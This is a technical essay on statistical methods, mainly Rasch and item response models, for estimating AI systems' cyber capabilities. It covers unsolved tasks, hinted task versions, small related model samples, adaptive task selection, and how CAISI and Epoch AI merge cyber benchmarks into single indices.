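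In a Bayesian analysis, the estimated difficulty of an unsolved task depends on the prior, which describes how plausible each difficulty is before anyone looks at the results. Suppose a system with an ability of 0 fails a task ten times. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 logits, the estimated difficulty is 3.0. If the standard deviation is 4 logits, the estimate is 4.8. The system's chance of success would be about 5% at the first difficulty and 0.8% at the second. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of prior. An analyst who reports a difficulty for an unsolved task should therefore also give the lower limit on that difficulty, or show how the estimate changes under a wider prior.

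### Twenty unsolved tasks in CWE-bench

Failures by several systems set a stricter limit than failures by one. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 250 defensive tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent gets a real open-source project in which the researchers planted vulnerabilities, and a description of the attacks the software should withstand. It has an hour to find and repair the vulnerabilities, without being told what or where they are, or how many there are. An attempt passes if the researchers' exploits no longer work and the software still does what it did before.

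Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts and solving 79.2% of the tasks at least once. Twenty tasks went unsolved by every agent.

Four failures by one agent are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, so they are very weak evidence of a task's difficulty. But all 11 agents failed each of the 20 tasks on every attempt, which gives 44 failures per task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model and found that the four leading agents have a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, the middle two 61% and the other five 42%. At those ability levels, 44 failures put a task's difficulty at least 2 logits above the leading agents' ability, which limits their chance of success to about 12% per attempt.

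The fit put 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent would solve each of them less than half the time. The 20 unsolved tasks must be among the 66, but at least one agent solved each of the other 46 at least once, so a task can be above the strongest agent's ability and still have been solved.

The limit of 12% depends on the assumption that a task is equally hard for all agents, and the CWE-bench results give reason to doubt this. Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts on 52 tasks, but other agents solved 32 of them. GPT-6 Astra, which is about as strong overall, solved 17 of the 52, and Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did. If agents differ in which tasks they find hard, ten agents' failures on a task are weaker evidence about an eleventh agent than the Rasch model implies. CWE-bench also counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider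 declines the request, so some agents may never have really tried a task that is recorded as unsolved.

### Placing a task through its hinted version

If systems sometimes solve a task with a hint, the evaluator can estimate the difficulty of the hinted version and add the hint's worth, h, which has to come from other tasks that systems solve both with and without the hint:

b(unaided) = b(hinted) + h

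Suppose a system fails all 20 unaided attempts at a task but succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts with a hint. Its 40% success rate with the hint puts the hinted task 0.41 logits above the system's ability, with a standard error of 0.46. On 30 other tasks, a hint lowered difficulty by an average of 1.5 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between tasks. The standard error of that average is about 0.15.

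The unaided task is then 0.41 + 1.5 = 1.91 logits above the system's ability. The uncertainties combine as

√(0.46² + 0.15² + 0.8²) = 0.93

so the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 3.7 logits. The 20 unaided failures also count as evidence, since they make the lower part of that range unlikely.

| Evidence | Estimated unaided success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unaided failures | none | up to 14% |
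| Hinted runs and the hint's average worth | 13% | 2% to 48% |
| Both together | 5% | 1% to 16% |

Both kinds of evidence were needed. The upper limit on the rate comes mostly from the failures, and only the hinted runs give any reason to think the rate isn't practically zero.

More hinted runs would not narrow the range much. With 100 runs instead of 20, the combined uncertainty in the hint-based estimate falls only from 0.93 to 0.84, because most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how much the hint helps on this task. An evaluator who averaged over tasks and used 0.15 as the whole uncertainty in h would get a range that is far too narrow.

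The method fails badly when the hint removes the step that makes the task hard. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding the vulnerable page and a 40% chance of exploiting it once found. Its unaided success rate is 0.4%. A hint that names the page raises this to 40%, so the hint adds 5.1 logits on this task. If the evaluator has learned from other tasks that such hints add 1.5 logits, they would predict an unaided success rate of 13%, more than 30 times the true rate.

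Cases like this are probably more common among unsolved tasks than among the tasks used to measure the hint. A task with one nearly impossible step tends to stay unsolved, so it never contributes to the average. The average therefore understates how much a hint helps on unsolved tasks, and the method makes systems look more capable than they are. A cautious evaluator might accept this error, but it could also delay the release of a harmless system.

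The evaluator can partly check the method before relying on it. They can take the hardest tasks that systems have solved unaided, hide those results, predict them from the hinted runs and compare. If the predictions are too high, they will probably be even further off for unsolved tasks. The evaluator can also test the search, which is the suspect step, separately. If the system fails to find the page in 100 attempts at the search alone, its search success rate is at most 3%. Multiplying this by the 40% success rate for exploitation limits success by this route to 1.2%, which rules out the estimate of 13% unless the system can get in some other way.

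Sometimes systems fail the hinted version too. The evaluator then has a lower limit on the hinted difficulty, and adding h to it gives only a lower limit on the unhinted difficulty. A stronger hint may produce some successes, but it usually also removes more of the work from the task.

### Predicting difficulty without running the task

If even hints don't help, an analyst could try to predict a task's difficulty from its description. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried this in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, using 5,230 tasks from 17 agentic benchmarks, including Cybench and METR's software tasks. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents, then trained a predictor to estimate the fitted difficulties of tasks without using any attempts at those tasks.

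To produce inputs for the predictor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task, its environment and the available actions, and writes out its reasoning without attempting the task. Smaller open models then process this text, and the researchers record each model's uncertainty about every next token (the entropy). The predictor also uses measures of how far the models disagree, a numerical summary of the text's meaning, and facts about the task's length, structure and benchmark.

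The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within a benchmark, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| Information used | Other tasks from the same benchmark in the training data | Benchmark entirely new |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Meaning of the text | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
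| Everything | 0.40 | 0.23 |

These correlations are modest. If difficulties within a benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a correlation of 0.40 leaves an error of about 1.8 logits, and 0.23 leaves 1.9. The hinted runs in the example above left an error of 0.93. However, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the prediction uses about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times.

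They also show that the AUC, a popular measure of accuracy, can make poor predictions look good. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, where the score is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. Giving every task the same difficulty yields an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty yields 0.806, and even the fitted difficulties yield only 0.937. *Agent psychometrics*, which predicted the difficulty of coding tasks, relied on this measure.

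A question's text seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty in simpler tests too. Paquin and Jain (2026) found in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that a language model given the full text of each multiple-choice question could predict only about 13% of the variation in difficulty.

Unsolved tasks pose an extra problem because the predictor learned from difficulties that are partly guesses. Krsteski and Meyer used priors centred on zero, which pull the estimated difficulty of every unsolved task toward the middle of the scale. Their predictor also ranks tasks only within a benchmark, so it can't be used by itself to estimate how many logits an unsolved task's difficulty lies above a system's ability. It may be most useful for setting a somewhat better prior, with a higher centre for tasks that look hard.

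The difference between predicted and observed difficulty can also flag broken tasks. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit of 138 frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found material defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One defective task, which left out information the agent needed, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, while a task with leaked solutions was 0.56 standard deviations easier. Two chosen examples don't show that the method works in general. But the audit matters for hints because a task may be impossible without a missing fact that the hint happens to contain. Systems will then succeed with the hint, and the evaluator will credit them with a chance of unaided success that they don't have.

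### A few dozen related models

Estimates of difficulty also depend on how many systems attempted the tasks. Wright and Tennant, in *Sample Size Again*, give a rule of thumb for tests of people. With 50 reasonably well-matched test-takers, an analyst can be 99% confident that an item's estimated difficulty is within 1 logit of its stable value, and with 200 the margin is 0.5 logits. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the error, and Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in simulations with up to 1,000 models. If the rule extends to smaller samples, 12 systems with one attempt each would place a task's difficulty only to within about 2 logits, a margin larger than the effect of many hints.

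An evaluator can estimate a new system's ability on 100 tasks from rough task difficulties, because errors on many tasks largely cancel. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated the difficulty of exam questions from groups of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were quite unstable, but no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than 0.3 logits. Errors don't cancel this way when the evaluator is estimating how much a hint helps on one task, or how difficult one unsolved task is.

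These rules come from exams, where thousands of students may take the same test, each having learned more or less separately. AI evaluators have a few dozen systems, and many are related. A developer releases several sizes of one model, other companies retrain it, and some laboratories train on the outputs of their competitors' models. Related systems tend to have learned about the same programs and to miss the same flaws, so testing a second one adds less evidence than testing an unrelated one.

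The loss can be large. If N systems come in families of m, and the task-specific strengths of two relatives have a correlation of r, the sample is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent systems. Thirty systems from six developers, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth ten.

Paquin and Jain's sample of 1,000 models from a public leaderboard included only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of original model and size. They consider this repetition harmless for estimating difficulty, and report that difficulty estimates from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts models from the same families in both halves, so the halves share those families' peculiarities and would agree even if quite different questions were hard for a new family. Splitting the sample by family would be a fairer test.

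There is some evidence of such peculiarities. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' average performance on questions about government and politics against their estimated ability, models derived from Mistral's models formed a separate band. They had different strengths from other models with the same average. CWE-bench avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because its 11 agents use models from 11 developers. SecProbe, a security benchmark described below, has 18 test-takers, but these are nine models, each run in two scaffolds, and the scaffold made little difference to the ranking.

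The spread of abilities can also cause trouble, because many programs assume that abilities follow a bell curve. A typical set of AI systems has a cluster of strong models, a cluster of cheap ones and perhaps one new system ahead of the rest. The bell-curve assumption may pull the estimate of that system's ability back toward the others, although it is the system the evaluator most wants to measure.

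Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods that recent benchmark studies had used. They simulated results in 18,000 conditions, using realistic difficulties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones, which include variational inference and a neural network, could produce unreliable difficulty estimates and even unreliable rankings when the set of models was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve.

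Unsolved tasks and small samples of models are both normal in dangerous capability evaluations. But a cyber test with 40 or 300 tasks is much smaller than a benchmark with 14,000 questions, so evaluators can probably use the classical methods and have little reason to use the fast ones. Krsteski and Meyer did use a fast method, variational inference, but with a much larger set of agents than most evaluators have.

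Analysts can also refit the model with one family of systems left out at a time to see whether the difficulties depend on that family. They can simulate results from the fitted model, with the same number of systems and the same clusters, to see how well the software recovers known difficulties. Each estimate should have an interval, especially for unsolved tasks, which have no contrasting responses. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to the neural method, points out that uncertainty matters most for items with few contrasting responses.

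### What repeated runs add

An evaluator with few models can run each one many times, which is not possible with students. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's results but do not add independent test-takers.

The difference is in the task effect u, the part of a task's difficulty that is specific to one system. If u has a standard deviation of 1 logit and systems succeed about half the time, the standard error of a single task's difficulty is roughly as follows.

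| Systems | Runs per system | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 0.39 logits |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.32 logits |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 0.19 logits |

Quadrupling the number of runs reduces the error far less than quadrupling the number of systems. With 12 systems, even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 0.29. The number of systems likewise limits how precisely hinted and unhinted scales can be linked.

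Repeated runs are still very useful for questions about the tested systems themselves. They can distinguish a 2% success rate from a 20% one, which four attempts can't do. They can also turn an unsolved task into a solved one, since a system with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. For a safety evaluator, that success may be the most important result of the test.

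### Choosing the next task

Because runs are expensive, it makes sense to choose the most informative ones. Adaptive tests for people do this by picking each question based on the answers so far. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to computer security. AI agents wrote its 353 tasks, each of which contains several planted vulnerabilities that the tested agent has to find and repair. The best agent repaired all the vulnerabilities in 28.33% of its runs.

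The rule for choosing a task uses its information at ability θ, which under the 2PL model is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of success and a the discrimination. When a is 1, this is the Rasch model's P(1 − P), which is largest for tasks that the agent solves half the time. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. After each result the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability, and then picks the unused task with the highest expected information.

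Luo and colleagues tested the rule on three models, each in two scaffolds, that had not been used to build the tasks or estimate their difficulties. Every test started with the same 20 tasks and continued with tasks chosen by the rule, at random, or in a fixed order. The table gives the typical error in estimated ability, compared with an estimate from all 353 tasks.

| Measure | Chosen by the rule | Chosen at random | Fixed order |
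|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 100 tasks | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| Error after 200 tasks | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.145 |
| Tasks needed for an error of 0.15 | 140 | 181 | 194 |

The adaptive rule needed 23% fewer tasks than random choice, a modest saving. The errors understate the uncertainty about the agent's ability because they leave out any error in the full estimate. Luo and colleagues' headline figure of 29.5% fewer tasks comes from a different experiment, on how many tasks they had to build before the collection measured all relevant levels of ability well.

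The choice of statistical model made little difference. A Rasch model ranked the agents almost as the 2PL model did (a correlation of 0.96), and the two models agreed on 16 of the next 20 tasks to run. This is reassuring for evaluators with few systems, who can't estimate discrimination well. The a² in the formula also creates a risk for these evaluators, because tasks whose discrimination is overestimated by chance will look especially informative, and the rule will favour them. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over the uncertainty in each task's estimates.

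### Choosing the next hint level

The same rule could choose hint levels if the program treated each combination of task and hint level as a separate item with difficulty b − h and picked the most informative one. Ueno and Miyazawa did something similar with students, giving the hint that brought the chance of success closest to a target. On a hard task, a hinted run can give several times as much information as an unaided one.

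That information is about hinted ability, though, and the evaluator usually wants to know unaided ability. If the benefit of a hint varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, more hinted runs by the agent won't reduce this uncertainty. The table gives approximate standard errors for unaided ability when all the runs are of one kind, ignoring task effects.

| Runs | All unaided (5% success) | All hinted (50% success) |
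|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.03 logits | 0.67 logits |
| 70 | 0.55 logits | 0.55 logits |
| 200 | 0.32 logits | 0.52 logits |

Hinted runs are better with a small budget, but beyond about 70 runs unaided ones are better, even though 95% of them fail. A program that maximised information per run would keep choosing hinted runs long after they had stopped helping. It should instead choose the run that most reduces the uncertainty in unaided ability, taking into account the uncertainty in h. It would then tend to start with hinted runs and move to unaided ones as results come in. Using both kinds of run also shows how much the hint helps this particular system.

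A program that gave hints on a task only after a model failed it would introduce bias. Including the task effect u in the model corrects for this, but it is simpler to use each result to choose the hint level for a different task.

Hint levels may also be out of their intended order on some tasks. Luo and colleagues tested a comparable assumption by building 30 sets of three matched tasks, designed to be easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task five times and passed 44.0%, 27.3% and 13.3% of the attempts, so the average pass rates followed the intended order. But only 73.3% of the individual sets fully did. With five attempts per task, some of the exceptions will be due to chance. A program should still estimate how much a hint helps from results, allowing the effect to vary between tasks, and not assume that Level 2 always makes a task easier than Level 1.

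An adaptive rule seldom picks a task that the agent will almost certainly fail, because the run is expected to provide little information. But an unexpected success on such a task would worry a safety evaluator most, so it would be sensible to reserve a fixed share of the budget for unaided attempts at the hardest tasks, regardless of which tasks the rule selects.

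## Combining cyber benchmarks into one capability estimate

A single cyber benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. Strong models soon solve nearly all of an easy benchmark, and weak models score close to zero on a hard one, so tracking cyber capability over several years requires merging benchmarks. Two organisations publish merged estimates: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Both organisations use the logistic curve of item response theory, but CAISI fits it to results on individual tasks and Epoch AI to the average scores of whole benchmarks.

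### CAISI's fit to individual tasks

To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the Rasch model because it is simple and predicts results well.

An ordinary Rasch fit weights every task equally, so a benchmark with thousands of questions would far outweigh one with 30. CAISI instead gives equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. A problem in its 30-problem mathematics test therefore counts nearly twice as much as one in its 58-problem test. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight but does little to separate the four models in CAISI's main comparison, because they all score 90% or more on the three current mathematics tests. A task that a model solves 96%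 of the time gives less than a sixth as much information about its ability as one it solves half the time.

CAISI also controls the scaffold and the token budget. On its hacking challenges, each agent may use 1 million weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including those the agent rereads, at 2%.

The fitted abilities are on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. One logit is about 174 points.

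| Model | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of success on any given task should be about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek solves a task 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 78% of the time. Given the intervals on the two scores, and assuming the errors are independent, the factor lies between about 11 and 18.

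The published averages show smaller gaps. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, the two models score 71% and 32%, a fivefold difference in odds. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty could explain this, since a standard deviation in difficulty of about 2 logits would shrink a 14-fold gap to a fivefold one. The 14-fold figure also draws on four other domains, so it isn't an estimate of how much better GPT-5.5 is at hacking.

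DeepSeek's 32% is also partly estimated, because CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and used item response theory to predict the rest. The fit produces an ability for DeepSeek and a difficulty for each challenge. The formula uses these to calculate DeepSeek's chance of solving each challenge it didn't attempt, and the average of these chances is its expected score on them. This works as long as the missing challenges are no harder for DeepSeek than their difficulty for other models implies.

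CAISI fits a separate Rasch model for cyber capability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the fit combines results from CTF-Archive, ExploitBench and two older tests, Cybench and CVE-Bench. By this estimate, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Each vulnerability has 16 flags. The agent earns the lowest ones for reaching the flawed code or crashing the program, and the highest for arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes.

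| Model | ExploitBench, flags captured | CTF-Archive-Diamond, challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, and those for ExploitBench look too small. They match the errors you would get by treating every flag in three runs of each task as an independent result, for 1,968 results in all. But the flags for one vulnerability tend to be captured or missed together, because an agent that can't crash the program won't take it over either. CAISI describes its Rasch model only for success and failure and doesn't explain how these partial scores enter it. If each flag counts as a separate task, the intervals on the cyber scale will also be too narrow.

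### Placing Kimi K3 from one benchmark

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model on the cyber scale using only ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so its interval is wider than those of the other models.

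Such a placement is possible because other models' results have already fixed the difficulties. The analyst looks for the ability θ at which the expected total equals the observed one:

Σⱼ σ(θ − δⱼ) = observed total

Here δⱼ is the difficulty of task j. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags and GLM-5.2 captured 24%. If all the tasks were equally hard, Kimi K3 would be 0.40 logits ahead on this test, or about 70 points. (GLM-5.2's score two weeks earlier had been 21.4%. A change in the set-up could explain the difference, but so could errors larger than the published ones.)

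The missing tests would make the ability estimate more precise. In a rough calculation, a model that scores 32% on 41 pass/fail tasks of equal difficulty has a 95% interval for ability of about ± 115 points. Adding 285 challenges, of which the model solves about 40%, would narrow the interval to about ± 40 points.

The bigger assumption is that Kimi K3's skill at building exploits represents its overall cyber skill. Widening the interval to account for the small number of tasks doesn't cover the risk that this is false. If models' exploit skill typically differs from their overall cyber skill by 0.5 logits, the interval should be about ± 205 points instead of ± 115, and running ExploitBench many more times would never bring it below ± 170. A difference of that size is plausible, since GPT-5.5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but well behind it on ExploitBench.

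ExploitBench may also understate Kimi K3's capability by testing the model where it is weakest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks, so such training data would contain little exploit work, and Kimi K3 could do well on ordinary benchmarks without having learned to develop exploits. This account of Kimi K3's training is speculative.

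The joint assessment includes one independent check, UK AISI's 32-step network attack, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The models rank in the same order on ExploitBench, so the placement is probably not badly wrong. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, yet on ExploitBench it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models.

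In a Rasch fit, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many flags it captured, not which ones. A model that captures 5 of the 16 flags on every vulnerability scores 31%. Another that achieves complete control on 13 vulnerabilities and captures nothing on the other 28 scores 32%. Their estimated abilities would be almost the same, though only the second model could take over a browser. Safety evaluators should therefore consider the code-execution count alongside the estimated ability.

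### Epoch AI's fit to whole benchmarks

Most developers publish a benchmark score but not the result of each task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, designed a method that needs only the averages:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the benchmarks despite the missing scores.

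The slope α largely measures how much the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, though it looks like the discrimination of the 2PL model. The averaging that makes a hint look weaker also flattens this slope. If every task follows the Rasch formula, the slope is about 0.65 when difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and 0.39 when the standard deviation is 4.

Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on these, where the curve is flat, so it is hard to estimate where the middle of the curve lies. New cyber tests have the same problem when they are released before models can solve much of them.

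Epoch AI used the method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates everything else together in a Bayesian fit. Unlike a point on CAISI's scale, an ECI point changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a gain of 10 ECI points roughly doubles the odds of success on WeirdML and multiplies them by eight on ARC-AGI.

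A model enters the general index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability level. For example, in the network attack reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The test therefore ranks both Astra models above Sol, but it can't measure the gap or compare the two Astras with each other.

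Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) merges about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber-ECI, and plots models' scores by release date. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A lead in months is a model's height above the trend line divided by the line's slope. Rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor, so the lead doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit. Epoch AI puts the general index's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate a 7-month lead would be about 8 points. This calculation assumes the trend is straight, and one model above the line is weak evidence that the trend has changed. On simulated data with no acceleration, a method that Ho and colleagues tested for detecting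 faster progress raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has since added 34 cyber benchmarks to the index's general ones, using a two-step fit. The first step estimates the difficulties and slopes of all the benchmarks together. The second holds these fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. In the first step, each model has a single capability value across all subjects, so the difficulty of a cyber benchmark depends partly on how the models tested on it did in mathematics and other fields. The method also forces each domain's index to rise at the overall pace of the general one, so it can show a sudden jump in cyber capability but not whether AI is progressing faster in cyber than elsewhere.

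The index also measures how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores as high as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier.

### Judgements behind the Cyber-ECI

CAISI decides how to run its tests, but Epoch AI mostly has to use scores that others have published. In June, Epoch AI made several choices so that these scores would be comparable.

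Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100% because some of their tasks are defective or impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it divided all CyberGym scores by 0.95. In ExploitGym, agents try to achieve code execution with 898 real vulnerabilities, but its builders estimated that only 60% to 70% of these permit it. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, which turns a raw score of 30% into 46%.

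The ExploitGym ceiling is less certain than the CyberGym one, but Epoch AI reports that any value of 50% or more gives similar results. This is probably because, when all scores are well below the ceiling, lowering it raises the adjusted scores together, which mostly just lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty. Small errors in the ceiling matter far more when scores are close to it. If two models score 85% and 92% on CyberGym, they differ by 0.7 logits with no ceiling, 1.3 with a ceiling of 95%, and 2.2 with a ceiling of 93%. Epoch AI suspects that 95% is still too high and that the strongest models have essentially saturated the test. It fits its model to scores, not logits, which limits the effect of a wrong ceiling, but CyberGym can no longer help much in comparing those models.

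The benchmarks also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most of the scores are for single attempts, but Anthropic's SCONE-Bench counts a task as solved if any of 8 attempts succeeds, OpenAI's capture-the-flag set allows 12, and OpenAI's cyber ranges allow 16. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them would score 34% with 8 attempts and 56% with 16. Allowing k independent attempts multiplies the odds of solving a task by at least k, so 12 attempts raise the log-odds by at least 2.5, more than the full set of hints did in RangeBench. If every model gets the same number of attempts, most of the effect shows up as a lower estimated difficulty for the benchmark, and the models can still be compared. The estimated difficulty of the capture-the-flag set, for example, is then the difficulty for an agent with 12 attempts.

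Mythos Preview came in two versions. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint, and others tested the much stronger version that selected organisations received in April. Epoch AI treats them as separate models. Pooling their results would have produced an estimate that matched neither version. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some commentators thought that Mythos Preview was no great advance.

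Less visible choices affect how much each source counts. UK AISI sorts its capture-the-flag challenges into four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI enters each tier as a separate benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. The tiers differ in difficulty, so separating them adds information, but it also gives one institute's challenges four places in the index. For each vulnerability in ExploitBench, Epoch AI uses the better of a model's results with and without "nudging", which favours models tested both ways. Epoch AI also had to leave out Mythos Preview's result on UK AISI's Cooling Tower range, because the institute hadn't published the average number of steps. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had completed it, so including the result would probably have raised its estimate.

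### Hint levels hidden in benchmark difficulty

The merged benchmarks also differ in how much they tell the agent about the flaw it has to exploit.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | Flaw described? |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | Yes |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable build of V8, with a description or patch | Yes |
| ExploitGym | A description of the flaw | Yes |
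| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application without its source code | No |
| SCONE-Bench | The code of a smart contract (a program that holds cryptocurrency) | No |
| UK AISI's ranges | A place on the network and an objective | No |
| OpenAI's ranges | An abstract objective | No |

ExploitBench includes the patch, which CyberGym provides only at its highest hint level. Neither Epoch AI's formula nor CAISI's has a term for hints. If a benchmark's tasks would have an average difficulty of b̄ without hints, and the description lowers that difficulty by h logits, the fitted difficulty is about b̄ − h.

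This can make two different tests look alike. Suppose one benchmark contains flaws with an unaided difficulty of 3 and gives a hint that lowers the difficulty by 2 logits, while another contains flaws with a difficulty of 1 and gives no hint. Both appear on the merged scale with a difficulty of 1, and a system with an ability of 1 solves half the tasks in each. Without the hint, it would solve only 12% of the tasks in the first. Converting a score on the merged scale into a chance of unaided success therefore requires knowing which benchmarks gave hints and how much the hints lowered the difficulty.

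The mixture can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose two identical systems each have an ability of 2 when the flaw is described and 0 when they have to find it. The first system's developer reports three benchmarks that describe the flaw and one that doesn't, and the second's reports the reverse. With equal weights and slopes, the first system's ability is estimated at about 1.5 and the second's at about 0.5. On CAISI's scale that difference would be 174 points, all of it due to the choice of tests. Kimi K3 is an extreme case, because its place on the cyber scale is based entirely on tasks that include the patch.

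Results look different on Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which gives agents no guidance on where to look or how to attack. The agents attack real systems, such as mobile devices and databases, with their normal defences on. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made meaningful progress on these tasks but produced no verified solution. The missing guidance may not be the main reason, since the defences also make the targets harder. A merged scale would include the effects of both the missing guidance and the defences in the benchmark's difficulty.

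Epoch AI recognises part of the problem. It explains that its benchmarks mostly measure building exploits, and it draws separate conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploitation, but that the size of the advance in discovery is unclear because no unsaturated benchmark measures the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which describe the flaw, but UK AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench also contribute to it without describing the flaw.

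Either organisation could add the hint shift h to its formula, but the existing data can't determine its value because every benchmark in the table is included at only one hint level. An analyst could add 1 to h and 1 to the unaided difficulty of every task that comes with the hint, and no predicted probability would change. To estimate h, some systems have to attempt the same tasks at two hint levels; adding more models or more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help.

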